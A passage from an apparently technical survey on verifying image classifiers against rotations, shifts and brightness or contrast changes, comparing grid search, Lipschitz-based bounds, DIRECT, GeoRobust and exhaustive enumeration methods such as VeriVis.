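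The formula also assumes that the locations of failures are independent of the grid, which isn't always true. Whole-pixel shifts without rotation need no interpolation, and a network with APS gives the same answer for all of them. A whole-pixel grid, however many points it has, will therefore find a failure in such a network only if the network already fails on the original image. But a single random half-pixel shift changes the answer of ConvNeXt with APS on 6.8% of images. Random draws, or a grid with an irregular offset, are a useful check against this kind of coincidence.

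### How wide are the failures?

There seem to be no published measurements of how wide failing intervals are. Engstrom and colleagues' pictures of failing angles show separate stretches of failures, but they come from a grid of angles and can't show detail finer than its spacing. On a 2° grid, a single failing angle with correct answers on both sides could belong to an interval of almost any width below 4°. Such pictures also overstate the typical width, because a grid is more likely to hit wide intervals than narrow ones. If an image's failing intervals were all 0.5° wide, a 2° grid would miss three, on average, for each one it hit.

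Studies of one-pixel shifts suggest that narrow failures are common. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, ran two tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. When they cropped a random square from each photograph and moved the crop one pixel diagonally, the network's answer changed for 5% to 14% of images across the networks they tabulated. When they instead shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it one pixel, the answer changed for 11% to 29%. The second test is less representative because the networks had not trained on small pictures with black surroundings. Both tests count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. Still, they fixed the shift in advance and did not search for one that caused failures.

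Azulay and Weiss also plotted the score of the correct class as an object moved sideways or grew one pixel at a time, and found sudden drops between neighbouring positions. They attribute these drops to the layers that keep only some positions. For example, a detector in the network might respond only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its field of view. If the next layer keeps every second position, the response survives when the eye is on an even pixel and disappears when it is on an odd one. The signal can therefore vanish and return as the image moves from pixel to pixel, so the margin could dip below zero and recover within a very short distance.

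Much larger and newer models also change their predictions over short distances. Shifman and Weiss moved a crop sideways through 32 neighbouring positions in one photograph of a golf ball, and DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" changed drastically within a few pixels. On their sample of 1,000 images, the worst shift changes DINOv2's label for 15.8% of images at a shift size of 9 pixels and for 6.6% at a shift size of 1 pixel. About 40% of the vulnerable images therefore change label right next to the original position, and the proportion is nearly the same for OpenCLIP (42%) and a ResNet-50 (45%).

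Training affects how fragmented the failures are. Yang and colleagues plotted the failing angles of 100 random CIFAR-10 images for several networks. The failing angles were more fragmented for networks trained on both original and transformed images than for networks trained on transformed images alone or with the penalty for differing scores. This held whether training used one random transformation per image or the worst of ten. The penalty pushes the network towards giving the same scores at every angle, so it plausibly smooths out isolated dips.

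The most fragmented of the three worst-of-ten networks also lost the largest share of its passes on the finer CIFAR-10 grid. That fits the calculation with three separate intervals, but the evidence is weak. The pictures were compared by eye and cover only rotations. In proportion to the failures already known, the finer grid added only slightly more failures on the fragmented network than on the network with the penalty for CIFAR-10, and slightly fewer for CIFAR-100.

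### Measuring it better

A better measurement would use nested grids, where each grid contains all the points of the one before. Halving every spacing of the standard grid gives 4,941 points, of which 4,166 are new, and the tester needs to run the new points only on images that passed the standard grid. For the first CIFAR-10 network in the table, 6,814 images passed, so the new points would take about 28 million forward passes, or 47 minutes at 10,000 images a second. The comparison by Yang and colleagues needed up to 75 million passes for the finer grid and gives only a lower bound on the new failures. Halving the spacings again gives 17 × 17 × 121 = 34,969 points and would take just under six hours.

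The order in which the new points are tested can save time. The 480 centres of the grid cells (4 × 4 × 30) are a good place to start because they are as far as possible from everything already tested and take only 3.3 million passes. Refining the angles and the shifts separately at first would also help. Yang and colleagues refined both at once, so we can't tell from their figures whether the missed failures lay between the tested angles or between the tested shifts.

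At each level, the tester should report the spacings, the number of images tested, the number of new failures, and the parameter values of each new failure, so that others can recompute the results. If the new failures fall from 3% to 1% to 0.3% of the remaining images, halving the spacings again will probably find few more. This extrapolation should be treated with caution, because the second refinement found more failures than the first for ConvNeXt with APS.

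Refining the whole box takes a lot of computation after two or three levels, so a tester can instead concentrate on where the network came closest to an error. With bilinear interpolation, the margin has to pass through small positive values before it becomes negative. For each image that passed, the tester could take the five grid points with the smallest margins and place a local grid of 5 × 5 × 5 points around each. This adds 620 new transformations per image, about a seventh as many as halving the spacing of the whole grid would add. Wang and colleagues' program GeoRobust uses a more elaborate version of this idea.

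Local refinement will miss a narrow dip where all the neighbouring margins are high, and the jagged curves of Azulay and Weiss suggest that such dips exist. A tester can estimate how many failures it misses by running the full refinement on a random sample of the images that passed, such as 500 of them. If the full refinement finds 20 failures in the sample and local refinement finds 15 of those, local refinement is missing about a quarter of them, and the tester can use that fraction to correct the total for the whole test set.

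## How fine must the grid be?

Repeatedly halving the grid spacing shows how many more failures a finer grid finds, but it can't show that none are left. That requires a limit on how fast the margin can change. Suppose an image's margin changes by at most L per degree of rotation, which makes L a Lipschitz constant of the margin. Each test the image passes then also rules out failures at nearby angles. If L is 5 and the margin at some angle is 8, the rotation must change by at least 1.6° for the margin to fall to zero, so the image is safe for 1.6° on either side. The grid proves the whole range safe if these safe intervals cover it.

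### Turning a grid into a proof

If the grid angles are h apart and include both ends of the range, every angle θ lies within h/2 of some grid angle g. Therefore

m(θ) ≥ m(g) − L·|θ − g| ≥ m(g) − L·h/2

If every grid margin exceeds L·h/2, the margin is positive at every angle in the range. For example, if L = 5 per degree (an invented value) and h = 2°, every grid margin must exceed 5 for this guarantee to apply. An ordinary grid search only checks for margins above 0, so an image whose lowest grid margin is 3 passes the search, but this doesn't prove that its margin stays positive between grid points. Reducing the spacing to 1° lowers the threshold to 2.5, which the image meets unless the margin at one of the new angles is 2.5 or less.

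Two neighbouring grid angles a and b give a better bound together than either does alone. Going from a towards b, the margin can fall no faster than L per degree, and the same holds going from b towards a. The two falling lines cross at the height

(m(a) + m(b))/2 − L·h/2

so it is enough if the average of each neighbouring pair exceeds L·h/2. In the example, margins of 9 and 3 prove the interval between them safe, although the 3 is below the threshold.

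The argument works only if some finite L exists. Copying the nearest pixel can make the margin jump, and then no L is large enough. Wang and colleagues prove that bilinear interpolation avoids this problem. As the lookup point moves sideways, the brightness changes at a rate equal to a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring pixels, so the rate can't exceed the full range from black to white per pixel moved.

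With d parameters, each has its own limit L_i and spacing h_i. Any point in the box is at most h_i/2 from the nearest grid point along parameter i, and the possible losses add up, so every grid margin must exceed

(L_1·h_1 + L_2·h_2 + … + L_d·h_d)/2

Suppose that for a CIFAR-10 image the margin changes by at most 5 per degree and at most 10 per pixel of shift in either direction. The standard grid and its successive halvings then give these thresholds:

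| Spacing | Points | Every grid margin must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2° and 1.5 pixels | 775 | 20 |
| 1° and 0.75 pixels | 4,941 | 10 |
| 0.5° and 0.375 pixels | 34,969 | 5 |
| 0.25° and 0.1875 pixels | 262,449 | 2.5 |

To reach a chosen threshold M with as few points as possible, the tester should give each parameter an equal share of it and put one test at the centre of each cell. If R_i is the length of the range of parameter i, the number of points is then about

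(d·L_1·R_1/2M) · (d·L_2·R_2/2M) · … · (d·L_d·R_d/2M)

For M = 5, the grid has 90 angles and 18 shifts in each direction, or 29,160 points. Halving M multiplies the number of points by 2^d.

If an image's margin stays above some positive value everywhere in the box, a fine enough grid will prove it safe. But no single spacing is fine enough for every image, because an image's lowest margin can be arbitrarily close to zero.

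### The worst possible function

It's natural to hope that a cleverer choice of test points would need far fewer of them. In general it wouldn't. Nesterov (2012), in *Lecture 1*, considers functions of n variables on a box with sides of length 1, where the value changes by at most L per unit of the largest change in any variable. He proves that a method that can only ask for function values needs at least

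(L/2ε)^n

tests to come within ε of the minimum on every such function.

The proof imagines an opponent who makes up the function as the test proceeds. The opponent divides the box into p^n equal cells and answers 0 at every point the method tests. If the method stops after fewer than p^n tests, at least one cell contains no test point. The opponent can then declare that the function dips to −L/(2p) at the centre of that cell and is 0 everywhere outside it, which contradicts none of the answers. So the method has missed the minimum by L/(2p). Choosing each point based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is 0.

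A uniform grid with one point at the centre of each cell has p^n points and an error of at most L/2p, and no method with the same number of points has a smaller worst-case error. If the margin is 1 at every tested angle between −30° and 30°, and L is 5 per degree, then no choice of 149 or fewer angles can prove the image safe. When the range is divided into 150 equal intervals, each 0.4° wide, at least one contains no test, and the margin could fall to zero in the middle of it.

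The standard grid is slightly worse than the optimum because it includes the ends of every range. With five evenly spaced shifts from −3 to 3 pixels, a shift can be up to 0.75 pixels from the nearest one tested. Testing shifts of −2.4, −1.2, 0, 1.2 and 2.4 pixels instead reduces that maximum distance to 0.6 pixels. With the invented limits above, spacing all three parameters this way lowers the threshold from 20 to 16.8. However, the grid then no longer tests the largest rotations and shifts, where grid search found most of the worst cases on MNIST.

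### Spacing in pixels

Testers rarely know L, so they need some other way to judge a grid. One is to ask how far each step moves the picture. A rotation by h degrees moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by about

r · h · π/180

pixels. The corners move furthest. On a CIFAR-10 image they are 22.6 pixels from the centre, so a 2° step moves them by 0.8 pixels. On an ImageNet image of 299 × 299 pixels they are 211 pixels away, and the same step moves them by 7.4 pixels. Engstrom and colleagues used the same 775-point grid for both, which makes it much coarser on ImageNet when measured in pixels. The last column gives the number of points needed if neighbouring tests may differ by at most one pixel, both in each shift and in the position of the corners:

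| Dataset | Corner movement per 2° | Shift step | Points at one-pixel spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 1,078 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 1,225 |
| ImageNet | 7.4 pixels | 12 pixels | 535,423 |

The ImageNet figure comes from 49 shifts along each axis (−24 to 24 pixels) and 223 angles about 0.27° apart. At an assumed 1,000 images a second, testing all 535,423 points takes about nine minutes for one photograph and just over six days for 1,000. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the standard grid already has more angles than one-pixel spacing requires, but its shifts are too far apart.

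The shift steps span more pixels on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, though they are about the same share of the image's width (4.0% and 4.7%). The two grids would be equally fine if a network's answer depended only on where the object sits in the frame, but the one-pixel experiments of Azulay and Weiss are evidence that it doesn't. Grid search therefore probably overestimates worst-case accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for networks of similar robustness, but nobody seems to have checked.

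One-pixel spacing is useful for comparing grids across image sizes and noticing when a step is obviously too large. But a grid that fine can still miss failures, since some networks pass every whole-pixel shift and fail at fractions of a pixel.

### Why L is hard to find

To turn any of these grids into a proof, the tester still needs L. The obvious approach is to split L into two factors: how fast the image changes with the angle, and how fast the network's scores change with the image. The first is easy to compute from the image, because it depends only on the differences between neighbouring pixels and their distance from the centre. The second is the Lipschitz constant of the network, which is hard to compute.

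Computing that constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for networks in general. An easy upper bound comes from multiplying together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, describe this bound as highly conservative. It assumes that the difference leaving each layer always points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which is rarely true.

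The errors multiply with depth. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the bound for the whole network is about a million. If the image also changes by one unit per degree, and the margin changes no faster than the network's output, this bound puts L at about a million per degree. To prove that an image with a lowest margin of 5 is safe, the tester would then need about 6 million angles for rotation alone. If the true L were 50, about 300 angles would be enough.

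The standard way to get a tighter bound is to solve one large optimization problem for the whole network, but this soon takes too much computation as layers are added. Xu and Sivaranjani's method breaks the problem into a sequence of small ones, so the computation grows only in proportion to the depth. It also computes a bound for a small ball of inputs around one image instead of for all possible inputs, and as the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the network's true slope at its centre. However, the method is for plain feedforward networks, and most of the tests described so far use ResNets or transformers. A ball around an image also contains noisy pictures that no rotation could produce, and the network's output may change much more in response to that noise than to a rotation. The tester would also need a chain of small balls to cover the whole path of rotated images.

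Measuring the slope at sampled points takes much less computation and works for any network. CLEVER, a well-known method of this kind, records the steepest slopes in batches of random samples and uses extreme value statistics to estimate how steep the function can get. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such estimates are often tight but give no formal certificate. The largest slope in a sample cannot exceed the true maximum, and it can be far too low when the samples miss a failure. Suppose the margin is 6.0 at 2° and 6.4 at 4°, so the observed slope is 0.2 per degree. If the margin is negative from 2.9° to 3.2°, it must fall by 6 within 0.9° and then rise by 6.4 within 0.8°, so L is at least 8, forty times the estimate.

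Some optimization methods multiply the steepest observed slope by a safety factor. Jones and Martins (2020), in *The DIRECT algorithm*, report that the result is sensitive to the choice of factor: too high makes the search slow, and too low can make it miss the minimum. A tester can avoid choosing one by turning the question round. For a single parameter, the grid proves an image safe for every L smaller than the lowest value of

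(m(a) + m(b))/h

over all neighbouring pairs. If that value is 6 per degree and the steepest slope between grid points is 0.5, the margin would have to change twelve times as fast as it was ever seen to change for a failure to fit between them. This isn't a proof, but it costs nothing beyond the grid search itself, and it picks out the images that deserve a finer grid.

Slope limits are much easier to prove for the brightness of a single pixel than for the margin. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) use slope limits for pixel brightness and a separate program to verify the network.

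### Refining only where the margin is low

Nesterov's worst function is flat except for one dip. Most real margins vary a good deal, and where they are high a few widely spaced tests are enough. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, published independently by its two inventors in 1972, uses a known L to decide where to test next. It starts with the two ends of the range. For each pair of neighbouring tested angles a < b, it computes the lowest value the margin could reach between them, which is the crossing point of the two falling lines, and the angle at which the margin could reach it:

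lowest possible value = (m(a) + m(b))/2 − L·(b − a)/2

angle = (a + b)/2 + (m(a) − m(b))/2L

It then tests the image at the angle where the lower bound on the margin is lowest, splits the interval there, and repeats. A tester who only wants to know whether the image is safe can stop once a test finds a negative margin or every interval has a positive lower bound.

Suppose L = 5 and the range is 0° to 10°. The margins at the ends are 20 and 16, so the lowest possible value is 18 − 25 = −7, at 5.4°. The algorithm tests 5.4° and finds a margin of 4, which raises the lower bound to −1.5 on both sides, at 4.3° and 6.5°. It tests those angles and finds margins of 7 and 6, so the bounds for the four intervals rise to 2.75, 2.75, 2.25 and 2.25. All four are positive, so five tests have proved the range safe. If 4 is roughly the lowest margin, a uniform grid that meets the threshold at every point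 needs a spacing below 1.6°, or eight angles. The difference in the number of tests grows if the range is longer and the margin is high elsewhere, because the uniform grid must use its fine spacing everywhere.

How much refinement can save in general is the subject of Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*. They ask how many evaluations a method needs to find the extreme value of a function and also certify that it is within ε of the truth. The best possible number, they prove, is nearly proportional to the integral over the box of

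1/(gap + ε)^d

where the gap is the difference between the function's value at a point and its extreme value. To prove that a margin is positive, ε can be just below the lowest margin itself. Gap plus ε is then almost exactly the margin, and the integral becomes that of 1/m(θ)^d. With one parameter, a region where the margin is 20 needs a twentieth as many tests as a region of the same size where it is 1. With three parameters, it needs one eight-thousandth.

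So refinement saves many tests when the margin is low in only a small part of the box, but none when it is low and flat throughout. As Bachoc and colleagues point out, finding the extreme value of a constant function takes a single test, but certifying it takes essentially a full grid, because a narrow spike could be anywhere. The images that need the most tests to certify are therefore those whose margin is small and positive across the whole box.

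With several parameters, the falling lines become cones, and finding the lowest point of their upper envelope is itself a hard problem. Bachoc and colleagues give a simpler method, certified DOO, which needs nearly as few evaluations. It divides the box into cells and tests the centre c of each. The margin in a cell can't be lower than m(c) minus L times the distance from the centre to the furthest point in the cell. The method splits the cell with the lowest such bound, tests the centres of the new cells, and repeats. The bookkeeping for n tests takes time proportional to n log n, which is negligible beside the time for the forward passes.

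### DIRECT: searching without knowing L

DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles") is an algorithm from 1993 that does away with the need for L. It also divides the box into smaller boxes and tests the centre of each. In the version that Jones and Martins describe, it works as follows:

1. Scale every parameter so that its range has length 1, and test the centre of the box. If the ranges are symmetric, this is the unchanged image.
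2. Along each parameter, test two more points, a third of the range to either side of the centre. With three parameters this makes six new tests.
3. Cut the box into thirds along the parameter whose two new points include the lowest value. Cut the middle third again along the parameter with the next lowest value, and so on. Each of the seven resulting boxes has a tested point at its centre, and the largest boxes contain the lowest of the new values.
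4. Choose which boxes to divide next, as explained below.
5. Divide each chosen box in the same way, but only along its longest sides. Return to step 4 until the budget runs out.

The choice in step 4 is the clever part. If L were known, the best box to divide would be the one with the lowest bound, m(c) − L·s, where s is the distance from the centre to a corner. Since L is unknown, DIRECT chooses every box that would have the lowest bound for some positive value of L. Suppose there are four boxes:

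| Box | Margin at centre | Size s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 |
| C | 7 | 0.5 |
| D | 6 | 0.2 |

Box A has the lowest bound if L is below 5, and box B has it if L is above 5. C's bound is always higher than B's, because B is just as large and has a lower value at its centre. For any L, A or B has a lower bound than D. DIRECT therefore divides A and B. Small values of L favour boxes with low values at their centres, which keeps the search near the worst point found so far. Large values favour big boxes, which makes the search explore. To avoid refining around the same point endlessly, DIRECT also requires a box to have a possible bound below the lowest value found so far by a small fraction of that value, typically 0.01%.

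DIRECT quickly finds the neighbourhood of the minimum but is slow to locate it precisely. For the simple function 1 + x + y, it gets within 1% of the minimum in 90 tests but needs 616 to get within 0.01%. This known weakness matters little to a tester who only wants to know whether the margin becomes negative, because they can usually stop early.

DIRECT's tendency to keep searching around the wrong minimum is more serious, given how many separate peaks Engstrom and colleagues saw in the loss. On a standard test function with many valleys, 255 of DIRECT's first 415 tests were near one valley that wasn't the deepest. The rule against polishing was switched off in that run, but the rule is weak when the lowest value so far is near zero, because it only requires a possible improvement of a small fraction of that value. If the lowest margin so far is 0.001, DIRECT will keep searching for improvements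 of a ten-millionth. Zero is the boundary between right and wrong for a margin, so the rule is weakest on the images closest to failing.

DIRECT also never tests the ends of a range, because it only tests the centres of boxes, though it can get arbitrarily close to the ends. It gets much slower as parameters are added, even ones that don't affect the result. On a two-variable test function, it needed 51 evaluations to get within 1% of the minimum. When Jones and Martins added a third variable that had no effect, it needed 839.

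### GeoRobust against grid search

GeoRobust, the program by Wang and colleagues, applies DIRECT to the margin. DIRECT typically divides one box of each size per round, but GeoRobust can divide several, because a graphics processor tests a batch of images almost as fast as one. GeoRobust also stops dividing a box once it has cut each side into thirds a set number of times, five or six in the experiments. This depth limit keeps the search from refining one minimum forever, which deals with the problem of margins near zero.

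The main comparison with grid search used a ResNet-50 that classifies 74% of unchanged ImageNet images correctly. The transformations were rotations of up to 20° either way, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and scaling by up to 10%. "Tests" means the number of forward passes per image.

| Transformations | Parameters | GeoRobust accuracy | GeoRobust tests | Grid accuracy | Grid tests |
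|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 58% | 667 | 58% | 2,000 |
| Scaling | 1 | 59% | 679 | 59% | 2,000 |
| Rotation and scaling | 2 | 54% | 1,096 | 56% | 5,000 |
| Shifts | 2 | 57% | 1,046 | 59% | 5,000 |
| Rotation and shifts | 3 | 46% | 1,187 | 49% | 10,000 |
| Scaling and shifts | 3 | 57% | 1,170 | 57% | 10,000 |
| All | 4 | 46% | 1,295 | 46% | 100,000 |

With all four parameters, GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image and the grid took 251 seconds. Random draws did worse than GeoRobust here, leaving accuracy at 49% after 8,000 tests.

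These savings are impressive, but the accuracies need careful interpretation. GeoRobust counts an image as verified only if its estimated lower bound for the margin is positive. An image can fail this test because GeoRobust found a failure or because the estimate was too low. Where GeoRobust's accuracy is 2 or 3 points below the grid's, it may have found more failures, or it may just have left more images undecided. In a separate comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, Wang and colleagues report the two cases separately, and the undecided share varies widely. For Swin, a vision transformer, accuracy falls from 80.2% to 34.6% when the failures found by the search are counted, but only 13.2% of images are verified, so 21.4% are undecided. For the large version of BEiT, the most robust model in the comparison, accuracy falls from 85.6% to 65.6% and 58.2% of images are verified, so 7.4% are undecided.

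The 100,000-point grid that GeoRobust is compared with isn't especially fine. If its points are spread evenly over four parameters, each parameter takes about 18 values, with angles about 2.4° apart and shifts about 2.6 pixels apart. GeoRobust matches this grid with far fewer tests, which shows that it is efficient, but both could miss the same narrow failures.

With only one parameter, GeoRobust is little different from a uniform grid. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a depth limit of five, it used an average of 244 tests per image. Five cuts into thirds make 3 to the power 5, or 243, equal intervals, so it evidently tested nearly every interval it was allowed to create. The 667 tests for rotation in the table are likewise most of the 729 that a depth limit of six allows. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results are still useful evidence about spacing. In all five comparisons, covering rotations of up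 to 10°, 30° or 50° and scaling by up to 30%, GeoRobust gave the same accuracy as a grid with 2,000 values. For rotations of up to 30°, a spacing of 0.25° therefore gave the same accuracy as a spacing of 0.03°.

### What its guarantee is worth after 1,295 tests

The convergence bound of Wang and colleagues also limits the error when the search stops early. After T rounds with n parameters, the lowest margin it has found is above the true minimum by less than

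K · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin after every range has been scaled to length 1. If the margin can change by 5 per degree, K is at least 200, because the rotation range is 40° long. With one parameter, 150 rounds bring the possible error down to 1.3. With four parameters they bring it down only to 57, which rules out nothing for an image with a margin of 10. An error below 1 would take about 1.6 billion rounds. The depth limit would have to be high enough as well, since the search can't get closer to the minimum than its smallest boxes allow.

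This kind of convergence is a weak guarantee. DIRECT keeps dividing its largest boxes, so it eventually tests a point near every point in the parameter space, but so does a uniform grid that becomes ever finer. Jones and Martins show that no deterministic method can do better if the function is assumed only to be continuous. If a method never tested some interval, adding a deep, narrow dip there would not change any of its results.

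GeoRobust verifies an image using an estimated lower bound on the margin. It calculates this bound from a single box, the one whose centre has the lowest margin so far. From that margin, it subtracts the most that the margin could fall inside the box at the steepest slope seen so far. Wang and colleagues observe that the estimate changes whenever the search finds a steeper slope, so the slopes it used before were too low.

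Even with the correct slope L, a bound on only the best box can miss a failure in another box. Suppose the true L is 5 per degree. The best box has a margin of 3 at its centre and extends 0.1° to either side, so the margin inside it is at least 2.5. Another box has a margin of 6 at its centre but extends 2° to either side, so its margin could be as low as −4. GeoRobust would still estimate 2.5 and count the image as verified. A sound version would use a proven L and take the lowest bound over all the boxes, as certified DOO does. This would need no extra forward passes, but many images that GeoRobust now counts as verified would become undecided.

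With four parameters, the gaps between tests are large. Dividing each range into six equal parts gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 cells. An average run of 1,295 tests must leave at least one cell untested, and that cell spans almost 7° of rotation, 7.5 pixels of shift along each axis and about 0.033 in scale.

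## When can every case be checked exactly?

The searches so far leave untested values between the tested ones, and ruling out failures there requires a Lipschitz constant that testers rarely have. Some transformations avoid this problem. If a transformation can produce only finitely many different images, a tester can run the classifier on every one of them. If it moves the image along a straight line in pixel space, a program can compute the margin at every point on that line, at least for some kinds of network.

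### Counting the images

Whole-pixel shifts are the simplest case. Shifting an image by up to 3 pixels in each direction gives 7 × 7 = 49 images, and testing them all finds the exact worst case. Testing all 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels that Michaeli and Soudry tried also finds the exact worst case, as long as only whole-pixel shifts are allowed.

Brightness changes are nearly as easy to check. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. A brightness change adds the same amount to every value, rounds the results and clips anything below 0 or above 255. Adding 7.3 and rounding gives the same image as adding 7, so only whole numbers matter. Adding −255 makes the image entirely black and adding 255 makes it entirely white, so there are at most 511 different images to check.

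A contrast change multiplies every value by a factor c. The value 100 becomes 80 at c = 0.8 and stays 80 until c reaches 0.805, where it rounds to 81. In general, the rounded result for a value v goes from k to k + 1 at

c = (k + ½)/v

A value v has about 0.4v of these breakpoints between 0.8 and 1.2, so the value 100 has 40. The sum over all values from 1 to 255 is about 13,000, but only roughly 9,700 of these are distinct points where the image changes, because bright values stop changing once they reach 255 and some breakpoints coincide (0.81 is a breakpoint for both 50 and 150). The image stays the same between neighbouring breakpoints, so one test per interval is enough. At 10,000 tests a second, this takes about one second per image and under three hours for the CIFAR-10 test set.

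### Hinge angles

Rotation also produces finitely many images if the software copies the nearest pixel instead of interpolating. In the earlier example of the output pixel ten columns from the centre, the lookup point for a rotation by α is (10 cos α, −10 sin α). As α grows from zero, the output pixel keeps copying the same source pixel until the lookup point crosses a border between two pixels. Between 0° and 30° the point crosses six borders, at about 2.9°, 8.6°, 14.5°, 18.2°, 20.5° and 26.7°.

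Nouvel and Rémila, in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, call an angle at which some pixel switches source a hinge angle. With the centre of rotation on a pixel, α is a hinge angle if there are whole numbers p, q and k for which

q cos α + p sin α = k + ½

Here p and q are the coordinates of the pixel, and k + ½ is the position of the border it crosses. If every pixel lies within a distance m of the centre, then p, q and k + ½ all lie between −m and m. Each has fewer than 2m possible values, so a full turn has fewer than 8m³ hinge angles.

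The bound is loose, and a rough count gives a closer estimate. During a rotation by φ radians, a lookup point at distance r from the centre travels r·φ pixels and crosses about 1.27 pixel borders per pixel travelled. Pixels that a quarter turn maps onto each other switch at the same angles, so the total is a quarter of the sum over all pixels, or about 0.12·φ·N³ for an image N pixels wide. For rotations of up to 2° either way on an image 299 pixels wide, the estimate is 227,000. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) report 225,552 in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*.

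| Dataset | m | Bound for a full turn | Estimate for a full turn | Estimate for −30° to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 64,000 | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23 | 97,000 | 25,000 | 4,200 |
| ImageNet | 212 | 76 million | 20 million | 3.4 million |

At 10,000 images a second, a tester could exactly check all nearest-pixel rotations within 30° for the whole MNIST test set in about 47 minutes. At 1,000 images a second, a single ImageNet photograph would take almost an hour. The estimates for the wide range are somewhat too high, because some lookup points leave the frame and stop contributing.

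Equally spaced angles can't cover every case, because hinge angles are unevenly spaced and some are extremely close together. Nouvel and Rémila store each hinge angle as its three whole numbers and sort them using only integer arithmetic, so rounding errors can't put two of them in the wrong order. They also point out that there are twice as many rotated images as hinge angles. At the exact hinge angle, some of the pixels that switch there can already be copying the new source while others are still copying the old one. A strict test therefore needs one image for each interval between hinge angles and one for each hinge angle.

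### Rotation and shift together

Adding shifts greatly increases the number of images to check. At 0°, all the lookup points cross a pixel border at the same moment, so only whole-pixel shifts matter. After a rotation, each lookup point is at a different place within its source pixel. As an MNIST digit slides one pixel sideways, its 784 pixels therefore switch to a new source pixel one at a time, and the same happens vertically. This gives about 784 × 784, or 614,656, images for each square pixel of shifts. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give about 22 million images at one fixed angle.

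Ngo, Kenmochi and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial structure of rigid transformations in 2D digital images*, worked out how the number of different transformed images grows when the angle varies too. In the three-dimensional parameter space, the values at which a given pixel crosses a given border form a surface. An image N pixels wide has 2N²(N + 1) such surfaces, which divide the space into regions that each correspond to one transformed image. Three surfaces typically meet in a point, so the number of regions grows like the number of ways to choose three surfaces, which is on the order of N⁹.

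Their program counted the regions exactly for tiny images, finding 29,631 for a 3 × 3 image, 2,487,053 for 5 × 5 and 457,270,393 for 9 × 9. If the number keeps growing as N⁹, a 28 × 28 digit has about 12 trillion, and testing them all would take around 40 years. These counts cover a full turn and large shifts. The usual box would contain fewer regions, but still too many to test for every image in a test set. The number grows even faster for some richer families of transformations. Ngo and colleagues list N¹⁸ for affine transformations (which add shear and separate scaling in each direction) and N²⁴ for changes of perspective, though only N⁶ for rotation with scaling.

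### VeriVis

Pei and colleagues built this kind of enumeration into a program called VeriVis. It finds a finite list of critical parameter values, chosen so that any value between two neighbours on the list gives the same image as one of them. The list depends on the transformation and the image size but not on the network, so VeriVis can test a system without access to its internals.

They applied it to twelve transformations: four filters (average and median blur, and two that replace each pixel with its darkest or brightest neighbour), contrast, brightness, covering part of the image, rotation, shear, scaling, shifts and reflection. The fifteen systems comprised six ImageNet classifiers, four networks that steer a car, and the commercial image-recognition services of Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. For a classifier, a violation is any transformed image whose top answer differs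 from the answer for the original, right or wrong. These are the results for VGG-19, a convolutional network, averaged over ten images:

| Transformation | Range | Images to test | Violations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average blur | 2 to 10 pixels wide | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 42 | 5 |
| Shifts | up to 10 pixels | 400 | 50 | 9 |
| Contrast | 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 3,496 | 225 |
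| Covering part | every position | 33,856 | 1,657 | 238 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 25,308 | 715 |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 2,456 | 1,799 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 61,593 | 1,864 |

More than a quarter of the rotations within 2° changed VGG-19's answer, and about a tenth changed ResNet-50's. These figures come from only ten images, so a few unstable ones could account for most of the violations. The running times are more reliable, and they explain why the ranges were narrow. Rotations of up to 30° either way would need about 15 times as many images, or three hours per photograph. For the commercial services, Pei and colleagues left out the transformations with long lists of cases because each query took up to a second and cost a tenth of a cent.

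Checking only the strongest setting would mostly work for blur, where violations usually occurred above some width and not below it. It could miss brightness violations, because failing and passing settings alternated irregularly, much as they do for rotation angles. Gradient search also did badly on brightness. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as it did, although there are only 200 settings to try.

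Pei and colleagues report that VeriVis verified 31.7% of images on average. The figure comes from tests of one network, MobileNet, on 100,000 images, using four transformations with three or four settings each. An image counts as verified if MobileNet's answer never changed, even if that answer was wrong, so the figure isn't a worst-case accuracy.

An exhaustive check also needs a complete list, and some of these lists are slightly incomplete. There are 201 whole numbers from −100 to 100, not 200, and 21 × 21 = 441 whole-pixel shifts of up to 10 pixels, not 400. The contrast list contains the factors m/n for whole numbers m and n up to 255, at which some pixel value lands exactly on a whole number. This list is right if the software drops the decimals. If the software rounds to the nearest whole number, the image changes when a pixel value crosses the halfway point between two whole numbers,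 and the list can miss some of the resulting images. For example, a factor of 0.998035 turns 255 into 254 and leaves every other value unchanged. No factor on the list produces that image, because none lies between 254/255 and 1. One step of brightness in the white pixels is unlikely to matter much, but a search that uses this list would not test every image.

### Why interpolation breaks the method

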